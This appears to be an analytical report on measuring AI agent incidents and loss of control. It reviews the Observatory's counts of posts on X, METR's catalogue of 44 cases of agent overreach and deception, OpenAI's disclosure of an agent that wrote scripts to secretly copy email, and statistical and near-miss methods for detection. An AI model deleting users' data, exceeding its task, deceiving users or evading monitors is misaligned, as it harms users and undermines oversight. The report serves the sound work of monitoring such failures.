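The first stage grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. The second stage merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690. In the third stage, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected the mistakes, which brought the final count to 698. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so it is unclear how much of the reading people did.

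The third stage was necessary to correct mistaken merges. In one case, the software had merged six posts about Claude deleting data, although they described six different losses, including a phone app's files in December and a Downloads folder in March. The software had linked each post to a similar one from around the same time, and these links joined all six into a chain.

The team also seems to have overcorrected when it split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. It describes one post as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase. A third was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. These errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the count partly reflects when people wrote about incidents rather than when they happened.

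### The counts so far

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32. The increase may reflect more use and more reporting as well as more misbehaviour.

The rate of incidents had fallen by June but rose again in July. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly twice the number in June, and more than 1,600 for the year so far. June must therefore have had roughly 5 incidents a day, half the rate of February and March. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the Centre's more precise figure of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March.

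The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the record was narrow. If both rates cover 30 days, they amount to 339 incidents in July and 315 in March. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 26 between two such totals, so the difference of 24 is not evidence of an increase since March. The doubling since June is far too large to be due to chance. Coverage of the July figure by The News International, Eastern Eye and the OECD's monitor adds no further evidence, because all three repeated the same count.

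Eastern Eye also reports that a growing proportion of the incidents involve enough deception or misalignment for the Observatory to class them as more severe. This proportion could be a more useful leading indicator than the total, since a surge of minor complaints would not raise it. Individual cases can still look trivial. In one, an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised afterwards but couldn't restore the other person's position.

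An incident reaches the Observatory only if a user notices it, understands that it is unusual and posts evidence on X. Most people who post are software developers, and many others can't share their work because it is confidential, so problems in hospitals or government offices are less likely to appear. The method also misses any successful deception, because a user who believes an agent's lie won't know to report it. It doesn't measure how often people use AI agents either, so 10 incidents a day could come from a million uses or a billion.

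Still, Shaffer Shane and colleagues published their search terms and full scoring instructions, so another group could repeat the study or try it on another site, such as Reddit. They also found that the AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. Posts on X can reveal, within minutes or hours, many small events that the news misses, though each one is weakly verified.

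### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers far fewer events. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR first collected them for a report on risks in February and March 2026. It found 18 in its own tests, companies shared two anonymously, and METR found the other 24 by having an AI agent search public documents. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

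The catalogue scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid discovery). Each scale has four levels, based on the oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The levels range from staying within the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the cases within each level. These levels are more useful for early warning than the amount of damage, because they show how close agents came to defeating a safeguard even when they did no harm.

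Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue, so the absence of such cases is less reassuring than it seems. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

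The catalogue also can't support comparisons between companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases because its models misbehave more often or because it publishes more. A regulator that ranked companies by such a list would give them a reason to publish less. The figure of 44 is also not an estimate of how often agents misbehave, because METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

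### Usage records held by companies

Developers can use their records to estimate how common a problem is, because they know how many conversations took place and can search the uneventful ones too. Public posts and incident databases lack this information. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. On a service with 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

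An ongoing condition like this is unlikely to be found through posts on X. Someone who is losing touch with reality may not recognise the chatbot's replies as a problem, and the Observatory's scoring instructions exclude posts by users who seem paranoid. News outlets would report only the few cases that end in a death or a lawsuit.

However, such a low rate is difficult to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 3,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.033%, nearly half of OpenAI's estimate. A detector that missed half of the affected users would instead lower the estimate. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare conversations. The estimate covers people who show signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

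*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe examples occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. With a sample this large, chance is a minor source of error, even for a pattern that occurs only once in 10,000 conversations. It is less certain whether the AI model that labelled the conversations labelled them correctly.

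Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations higher than others. People rarely complain about something they like, so a system that relied on complaints or public posts would miss much of this harm. A company that trained its models on the ratings might make the problem worse.

Companies also need to find problems they didn't think to look for. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, does this by clustering conversations without having staff read them. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. To protect privacy, the system removes groups with too few users, and analysts look at those that remain. They might find, for instance, that many people have begun asking for help with the same kind of fraud.

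The privacy rule makes clustering less sensitive to the weakest signals. If a cluster needs at least 50 users, a new kind of failure that has affected 12 people will stay hidden until it reaches 50. A lower minimum would reveal it sooner but make it easier to identify someone from a cluster's description. A company could partly avoid this problem by searching specifically for the most dangerous behaviours and using clusters for everything else.

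### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's or Anthropic's analysis, because they don't have the conversations. They can't see which conversations a detector rejected, or which customers' data the company left out. If a company reports next year that its rate has halved, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its chatbot has improved or its detector has become stricter.

An independent group could test a company's detector without seeing users' data. The group could write several thousand artificial conversations, label them, and have the company run its detector on them. The results would provide an estimate of how many cases the detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm. The group would have to keep the conversations secret until the test so that the company could not tune its detector to them. An auditor with access to the records would still have to check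 whether the company had picked a representative sample of real conversations.

Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose events that had no visible effect. On 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure. No recipient could have noticed anything, so this near miss would probably not have appeared in the news or public posts if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

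### Traces that other organisations could watch

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask what else could reveal that an AI system is operating outside human control. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 experts in areas such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the investigation of weapons programmes. They then listed 12 observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to observe and how much it would help detection. These are some of them, in general terms:

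| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| A plausible account from the system that hides the extent of what it is doing | Medium | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies of the system | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
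| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Entries in incident databases | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

Procurement records and budgets are on the list because an organisation that uses AI legitimately can also lose control of it. As a system proves useful, its operators may check its work less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to delegate. Bollinger and colleagues consider this a more immediate concern than an agent that escapes and gathers resources, because it could happen with the abilities AI systems already have. To detect it, investigators would have to watch the people as well as the system. For example, a hospital could record how often its staff overrule an AI tool. If the rate fell from 8% to 1% while the tool's accuracy stayed the same, the staff had probably stopped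 checking.

The ratings are informed judgments, since Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of loss of control to test the traces on when they published in June 2026. The high rating for published conversations does not independently support the Observatory's method, because the paper cites the Observatory's results for that rating and Shaffer Shane was its expert adviser.

Flagging unusually thorough work could produce many false alarms, because an agent may do more than its task requires for harmless reasons. This trace would be more useful combined with another, such as an account of the work that does not match the agent's logs.

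Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders could monitor their three highest-priority kinds of evidence without help from AI companies or national security agencies, but this is truer of published conversations than of the other two. They acknowledge that cloud providers and similar companies are the ones that can see traffic to large models, and they rate unexpected copies as hard to detect without a regulator's access. They conclude that public sources can reveal anomalies and help justify access to private data, but can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their proposed international monitoring organisation would therefore have arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data.

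## Telling a real rise in harm from more use and more reporting

The Loss of Control Observatory's count of incidents, which comes from users' posts on X, rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Any count of this kind is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose people run 10,000 agent sessions a day, one session in 1,000 goes wrong, and users report one failure in ten. That makes one report a day. Reports will rise to two a day if use doubles, if agents fail twice as often, or if users become twice as likely to report a failure. Only a higher failure rate would mean the agents had become more dangerous.

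The share of AI incidents that gets reported is hard to estimate because an incident can drop out of the record at several stages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and pass it on, and then the people running a database have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the incidents that reach each stage get through it, only 1.6% end up in the database. If publicity then raises the share getting through one stage from 50% to 75%, the database's count rises by half with no change in harm.

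### What is left of the 4.9-fold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that posts on related subjects grew 1.7-fold during their study. If people's willingness to post about misbehaving AI grew by the same factor, dividing the 4.9-fold rise by 1.7 leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold to explain. If the use of agents also tripled, that would explain all of the remaining rise, and harm per use would be about 4% lower than before. Use would have to grow about 32% a month to triple in four months. The Observatory doesn't measure use, so the tripling is only an assumption.

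Dividing by both numbers may correct for the same thing twice, because people who use agents more also post about them more. The answer depends on how much of the growth in posts came from use:

| Growth in agent use | Reason for the 1.7-fold growth in posts | Change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | People post more readily | 2.9 times |
| Threefold | People post more readily | 0.96 times |
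| Threefold | More people use agents | 1.6 times |

Whether the rate of harm rose can also depend on the unit of exposure. If the number of sessions tripled and each session ran twice as long, total hours grew sixfold, so harm per session could have risen while harm per hour fell.

More use can't easily explain why the rate of incidents halved between March and June and then doubled in July. Unless use also halved by June, either the agents behaved better that month or users posted less about them.

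### Correcting news counts for delay, use and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily people turn incident counts into claims about risk. The AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline that called the post a study and described the fraud as industrial in scale.

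One method borrows from public health, where governments had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. It assigns each type of AI incident to one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but order audits for one that is expanding rapidly.

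Before choosing a phase, they adjust the counts in three ways. The first adjustment is for delay, since recent months look too quiet until the reports arrive. If past records show that 40% of incidents reach the database within a month, and six have arrived for last month, the corrected count is 6 / 0.4 = 15. The second is for exposure, such as miles driven. The third is for media attention, which they measure by the number of Google searches. For deepfakes they combine the last two in a regression:

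log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*² + *b*₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Here *t* is time, and excess risk is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and expected counts. The formula's time trend already allows for smooth growth, so excess risk measures departures from a smooth curve and can stay flat while harm per use steadily rises.

A hidden Markov model can also look for changes in the adjusted series. It assumes that each month belongs to one of several unobserved states, such as "quiet" or "crisis". Each state has its own typical range of counts and a certain probability of changing to each of the others. The software starts with a guess at these ranges and probabilities, estimates how likely each month is to belong to each state, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Unlike a fixed limit, the model takes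 neighbouring months into account, so a single high count in a quiet period doesn't necessarily mean a new state.

PELT (short for "pruned exact linear time") looks for change points in a finished series, whereas CUSUM works as the data arrive. It divides the series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest total cost:

cost = sum of squared distances from each segment's mean + *ρ* × number of breaks

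The penalty *ρ* stops PELT from adding a break for every small fluctuation. For example, if the monthly counts are 1, 1, 2, 1, 5, 6, 5, 6, the squared distances from the mean add up to 37.9 without a break. With a break after the fourth month, the squared distances from each segment's mean add up to 1.75, so the break is worthwhile at any penalty below about 36. Further breaks could reduce the total by at most 1.75, so PELT would add only one break if the penalty were 3.

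### The test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such methods. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports.

The news-based counts barely tracked the mandatory ones. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Shifting the news series by two months, to allow for late coverage, raised it only to 0.199. The phases assigned to the two series matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

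The paper describes the overlap between the two series as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. It doesn't explain the difference. The correlation is too weak to be statistically significant either way, since it would have to reach about 0.21 with 85 months or 0.23 with 74.

PELT found five change points in the mandatory reports and three in the news, and only two dates matched. The most revealing difference involves Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average in the news series was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of coverage. PELT placed a break in Cruise's mandatory reports in the month of the suspension,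 so the algorithm can work when the data are good.

The comparison is unfair to the news data in some respects. The news database covers several states and includes Tesla's driver-assistance system, whereas the mandatory reports cover only California's testing programme. The news series also has less than one incident a month. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and the news picked up a random one in twelve, the correlation between the two series would be only about 0.4. The actual correlation is far lower, so the small number of news incidents can explain only part of the poor match.

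The hidden Markov model failed for a simpler reason. The monthly incident counts took only five values, from 0 to 4, and more than half were 0. The model assumes that each state's counts follow a bell curve, so it can fit such data almost perfectly by placing a very narrow curve at 0, another at 1, and so on. The states then merely repeat the counts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they used six states to match their six phases. They suggest using a version designed for small whole numbers instead.

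Dividing incidents by mileage suggests that risk may have fallen. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would mean a drop from about 2.2 to 1.1 over four years, but a slope that large would arise by chance about one time in four if there were no real trend. Abraham and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign that the incidents came from more driving rather than more danger per mile. The data are compatible with that explanation but too noisy to establish it.

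They conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. As an example, they read the news reports from California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This history is plausible, but they had also analysed the mandatory reports, so a panel without those reports might not have picked the same dates.

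### When deepfake incidents took off

There are no mandatory reports of deepfake incidents to check counts against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To adjust for exposure, they used the stars that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. The adjusted series showed an upward break in March 2022, while raw counts stayed near zero until 2023. If an analyst could have detected the break at the time, the adjustment would have given most of a year's warning.

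The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But its list of tools describes Roop as the one that "triggered the 2023 viral explosion". Roop took off too late to explain the break, and it fits the later rise in raw counts better.

The date of the break also depends on the settings. In their main analysis, Abraham and colleagues give the stars a half-life of 24 months and find the break in March 2022. When they tested different half-lives, six and twelve months both put it in February 2022. The same test put it in September 2021 for 24 months, even though the half-life and penalty matched the main analysis. A lower penalty produces five segments instead of three, and the first with above-average risk begins in January 2023, when the raw counts began to rise sharply. An analyst who waited for above-average risk under this setting would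 therefore have had no advance warning. In every version, the period after 2022 differs from the years before 2021, but the raw counts already show that difference.

There are deeper reasons to doubt the lead time. The regression and PELT both used data up to September 2025, so they found the March 2022 date only in hindsight. Before the break, the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, so most months had none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the paper gives no rule for such months. Any small number used in place of zero would have affected the size of the jump.

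GitHub stars are also a poor measure of use, since someone can star a tool without ever running it, and a fraudster can use a commercial app that isn't on GitHub. Adjusting for stars greatly changes the estimated risk. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal. They call the years since 2022 "endemic unmitigated", but under their own six-phase rules the same data would count as "endemic mitigated".

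They also tested whether laws and company policies had reduced the risk, by comparing the three months before each of 22 events with the three months after. By this measure, TikTok's August 2020 policy update was a clear success. But at 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, each three-month window would contain about one incident, so the result may depend on the timing of one or two news stories.

### Asking a narrower question

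Mengesha and colleagues' framework starts with the question instead of the database. Their template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the period. They replace "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?", which has no clear answer, with a narrower question: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per year does a chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them? This wording defines both the exposure (the conversations in which people seek support) and the harm (the bad replies).

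The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence there is. The first tier is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that the law requires. The second combines partial sources, and the third relies on experts to give a plausible range. If their range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst abstains. Otherwise the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

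| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement and built an estimate from several sources. They put the number of weekly US chatbot users at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied this rate to all chatbots. They also used OpenAI's tests of how its models reply in difficult conversations of this kind. From these they estimated that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were:

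| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew, so the category is "mitigating". The name can mislead, since on these figures 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

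To show how sure they are, they treat each of the four estimates as uncertain by a factor *u*, so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. They chose *u* = 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws many random values for the four quantities and calculates two trends for each draw:

exposure trend = ln(*E*₂ / *E*₁)

harm-per-use trend = ln(*H*₂ / *H*₁) − ln(*E*₂ / *E*₁)

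*H* is harm, *E* is exposure, and the subscripts mark the two years. A draw goes into one of the four categories if each trend is clearly above or below zero, and any other draw counts as unclassifiable. The reported result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

The method deliberately adjusts these figures to be cautious, so they are not simple probabilities. With the inputs above, about 82% of draws fall under "mitigating" and 14% under "escalating". The method treats the difference, about 69%, as its confidence in the direction of harm per use. It divides that 69% between the categories in proportion and moves the rest to "unclassifiable". The estimated chance that chatbots became safer is the unadjusted 82%.

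Even that figure comes from drawing harm and exposure independently, which doesn't fit this case because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both and largely cancel out. The estimate then depends mainly on the fall in the share of bad replies, from 60% to 33%, which comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the estimate is too favourable, and counting users more accurately wouldn't correct it.

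Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, the number of bad replies would have risen to roughly 600,000 in July and then fallen to about 130,000 in December, close to its level in January 2024. Comparing December with July would therefore have shown a steep fall in total harm, even though the yearly figures show a rise.

Incident databases would have given a very different result. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of harmed people or conversations in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because two of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users instead of single cases. Mengesha and colleagues use such counts only as a lower limit on harm. Their software reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matches, so it would not have reported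 one from the database alone.

The framework worked better for self-driving cars because federal law requires crash reports. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage is the least certain figure because it uses the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The crash rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher. Both are below the 2024 rate, which is good reason to trust that the rate fell.

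In three other cases they abstained. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed. For wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, they had no reliable estimate of the total number of cases. For investment scams that use deepfakes, complaints about all kinds of investment fraud rose by half, but no source gave the number of attempts. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, named a phase for deepfakes based on GitHub stars. The two papers address somewhat different questions, but abstaining seems the better choice when the only measure of exposure is so loosely connected to use.

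### Comparing groups instead of totals

Another approach avoids estimating total use. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask whether one group makes up a larger share of reports than of all users. If use doubles in every group, or everyone becomes more willing to report, the shares don't change, so neither causes a false alarm.

For each group *G*, let *μ*⁰ be its share of users and *μ* its share of reports. The test compares two hypotheses:

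no alarm: *μ* ≤ *βμ*⁰  alarm: *μ* > *βμ*⁰

The factor *β* sets how much over-representation to tolerate, and it has to allow for groups that report more readily. If a group produces at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, and its share of reports is at least *β* times its share of users, its true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, that is 1.4 times. If the group might report 1.75 times as readily, the same result would not show that its risk is above average.

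The harder problem is that reports arrive one at a time, and someone who runs an ordinary test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues adapt statistical methods that remain valid however often the analyst looks. One of them resembles a series of bets against the "no alarm" hypothesis. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 for each group and after each report multiplies it by:

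1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*⁰)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, *λ*, is between 0 and 1, and the bettor chooses it before seeing the report. The test statistic is the logarithm of the stake.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and *β* is 2, so the test allows up to 20% of reports to come from the group. With *λ* = 1, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 1 and the bettor can't expect to gain. If half do, the stake grows by about 20% per report.

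The alarm sounds when the stake reaches the number of groups divided by *α*, the accepted chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and *α* = 10%, the threshold is 290. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 290, so the chance of a false alarm in any of the 29 groups is at most 10%. In the example, a group that accounts for half of the reports would trigger the alarm after about 31 of them.

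Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that young men have the highest risk. The team fed the reports from the US government's vaccine database into the test in the order in which they had arrived in 2021:

| Over-representation tolerated (*β*) | Alarm for men aged 18–29 | Alarm for boys aged 12–17 |
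|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 61 reports, 23 March | After 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | After 69 reports, 28 March | After 259 reports, 11 May |
| 3 | After 80 reports, 5 April | After 302 reports, 15 May |

The alarm for boys came later partly because vaccination of 12- to 15-year-olds began only in May. A simpler test, which compares a running count with a limit, flagged the young men on 22 February after 34 reports when *β* was 2. However, its false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately, and the strict version took 69 reports. To check whether the result depended on the order of the reports, the team shuffled them 100 times. By the hundredth report, the betting test had found an affected group in about 80 of the 100 runs, the approximate test in all of them, and the strict test in about 20.

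This is much stronger evidence of early detection than the deepfake study provides, because at each point the test used only the reports that had arrived by then. The test still benefits from hindsight, since the team knew to look at myocarditis, though Dai and colleagues reply that case studies had already raised suspicion in early 2021. Searching for 100 side effects across the 29 groups would raise the required stake from 290 to 29,000, but in the example above the number of reports needed would rise only from 31 to 56.

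For AI agents, the groups compared could be versions of a product. If one version handles 10% of sessions but accounts for half of the reports of deleted files, a regulator could detect the imbalance within a few dozen reports. The developer would have to disclose each version's share of use, but not total use, which companies may consider more sensitive. The test would miss a fault that affected all versions equally, because each version's share of reports would stay the same.

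Duplicate reports would be a serious problem, because the basic method assumes that reports are independent. In the example, ten posts in a row about one event would multiply the stake by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and set off the alarm on their own. The Observatory found 112 posts about a single agent's misbehaviour, so it would have to remove duplicates before running such a test.

### Disproportionality analysis

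Drug-safety researchers use a related method that needs no data on use. Disproportionality analysis asks whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Deleted files | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other agents | 40 | 860 | 900 |

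Deleted files account for 30% of the reports about Agent A and 4.4% of the reports about the others, a ratio of 6.75. Another common measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (30 × 860) / (70 × 40), or 9.2, with a 95% interval from about 5.4 to 16. If Agent A had ten times as many users, both numbers in its row would grow tenfold and neither ratio would change.

The drawback is that the result depends on how often people report an agent's other problems. If complaints about Agent A's other faults tripled to 210, deleted files would fall to 12.5% of its reports and the first ratio to 2.8, even though it deleted as many files as before. An agent that was worse than its rivals by the same factor on every problem would not stand out at all. Dai and colleagues' test avoids this by comparing reports with use, but it requires data on each group's share of use. Database operators could start with disproportionality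 analysis and ask developers for usage shares when a ratio looks high. If they recalculated the ratios every week, they would also have to correct for repeated checking.

### Sparse data and when to abstain

Hidden Markov models and PELT are poor choices when a database records fewer than one incident a month. They are better suited to mandatory reports or a developer's own records, which provide enough events to estimate how much the counts normally vary. A comparison between groups can be informative with a few dozen reports that identify the product, but it can't show whether harm is rising overall. For that question, Mengesha and colleagues' framework suits sparse data best of the three, mainly because it requires the analyst to state what is unknown about use and allows the answer "unclassifiable".

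We can apply their way of handling uncertainty to the Observatory's figures. Suppose that agent use grew threefold, give or take a factor of 2, and that people became 1.7 times as likely to post, give or take a factor of 1.5. After allowing for chance in the counts, harm per use would be between 0.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level, with 95% confidence. That range includes both a large fall and a large rise, so the right classification is "unclassifiable". The count rose 4.9-fold, but it would have had to rise about twelvefold to show that harm per use had gone up.

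Abstaining from a judgment about the trend is right when the plausible range includes both a rise and a fall that would matter. Acting may still make sense, since even a small chance of escalation can justify a response that takes little effort. Total harm may also be high enough to justify action even if harm per use is falling, as with the 4 million conversations in the chatbot case.

An abstention also shows which missing number would help most, which for the Observatory is agent use. If developers published monthly sessions accurately enough to reduce the uncertainty about growth in use from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.1, the range for the change in harm per use would narrow to between 0.6 and 1.6 times. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about how readily people post. A regular survey could measure this by asking users whether an agent had misbehaved and whether they had told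 anyone.

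## Near-miss reporting and bodies that combine signals

Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. Older industries have the same problem, but they have learned a great deal from the many events that fell short of an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events.

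### Aviation protects people who report

In late 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance to land, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes identifying details from the reports. Reporters also get limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation.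 The immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report mistakes such as straying from an assigned altitude, but it does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, but NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens. A rise in reports could just mean that more pilots had heard about the immunity.

A second source can sometimes help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose an AI company reports 80 incidents, users report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The company caught 20 of the users' 50 incidents, or 40%. If the lists are independent, the company's 80 reports are also about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 200. In practice, a dramatic incident is more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

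Aviation has such an estimate for one hazard, collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study that found the FAA's systems captured 91% of these collisions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

### Nuclear regulators score how close an event came

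An ASRS report describes what went wrong but gives no probability that it would have ended in disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated such probabilities since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts take an event as given and calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage, meaning that the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail:

CCDP = P(core damage | event) = sum, over all accident sequences, of the probability that every remaining safeguard in the sequence fails

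CCDP stands for conditional core damage probability, and an accident sequence is one route from the event to core damage.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Either of two diesel generators can supply emergency power, and each has a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the reactor, with a 5% chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 50,000. If one generator was already out of service for repairs, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. As long as the reactor stays cool and nobody is hurt, the two events look the same from outside the plant, even though core damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

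The commission classes an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000. For a fault that persists without setting off an event, the score is the increase in risk while the fault lasted:

ΔCDP = P(core damage with the fault) − P(core damage over the same period without it)

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The commission scored this and other faults at the plant at about six in 1,000. No accident had happened, but the score placed the faults among the most serious precursors on record.

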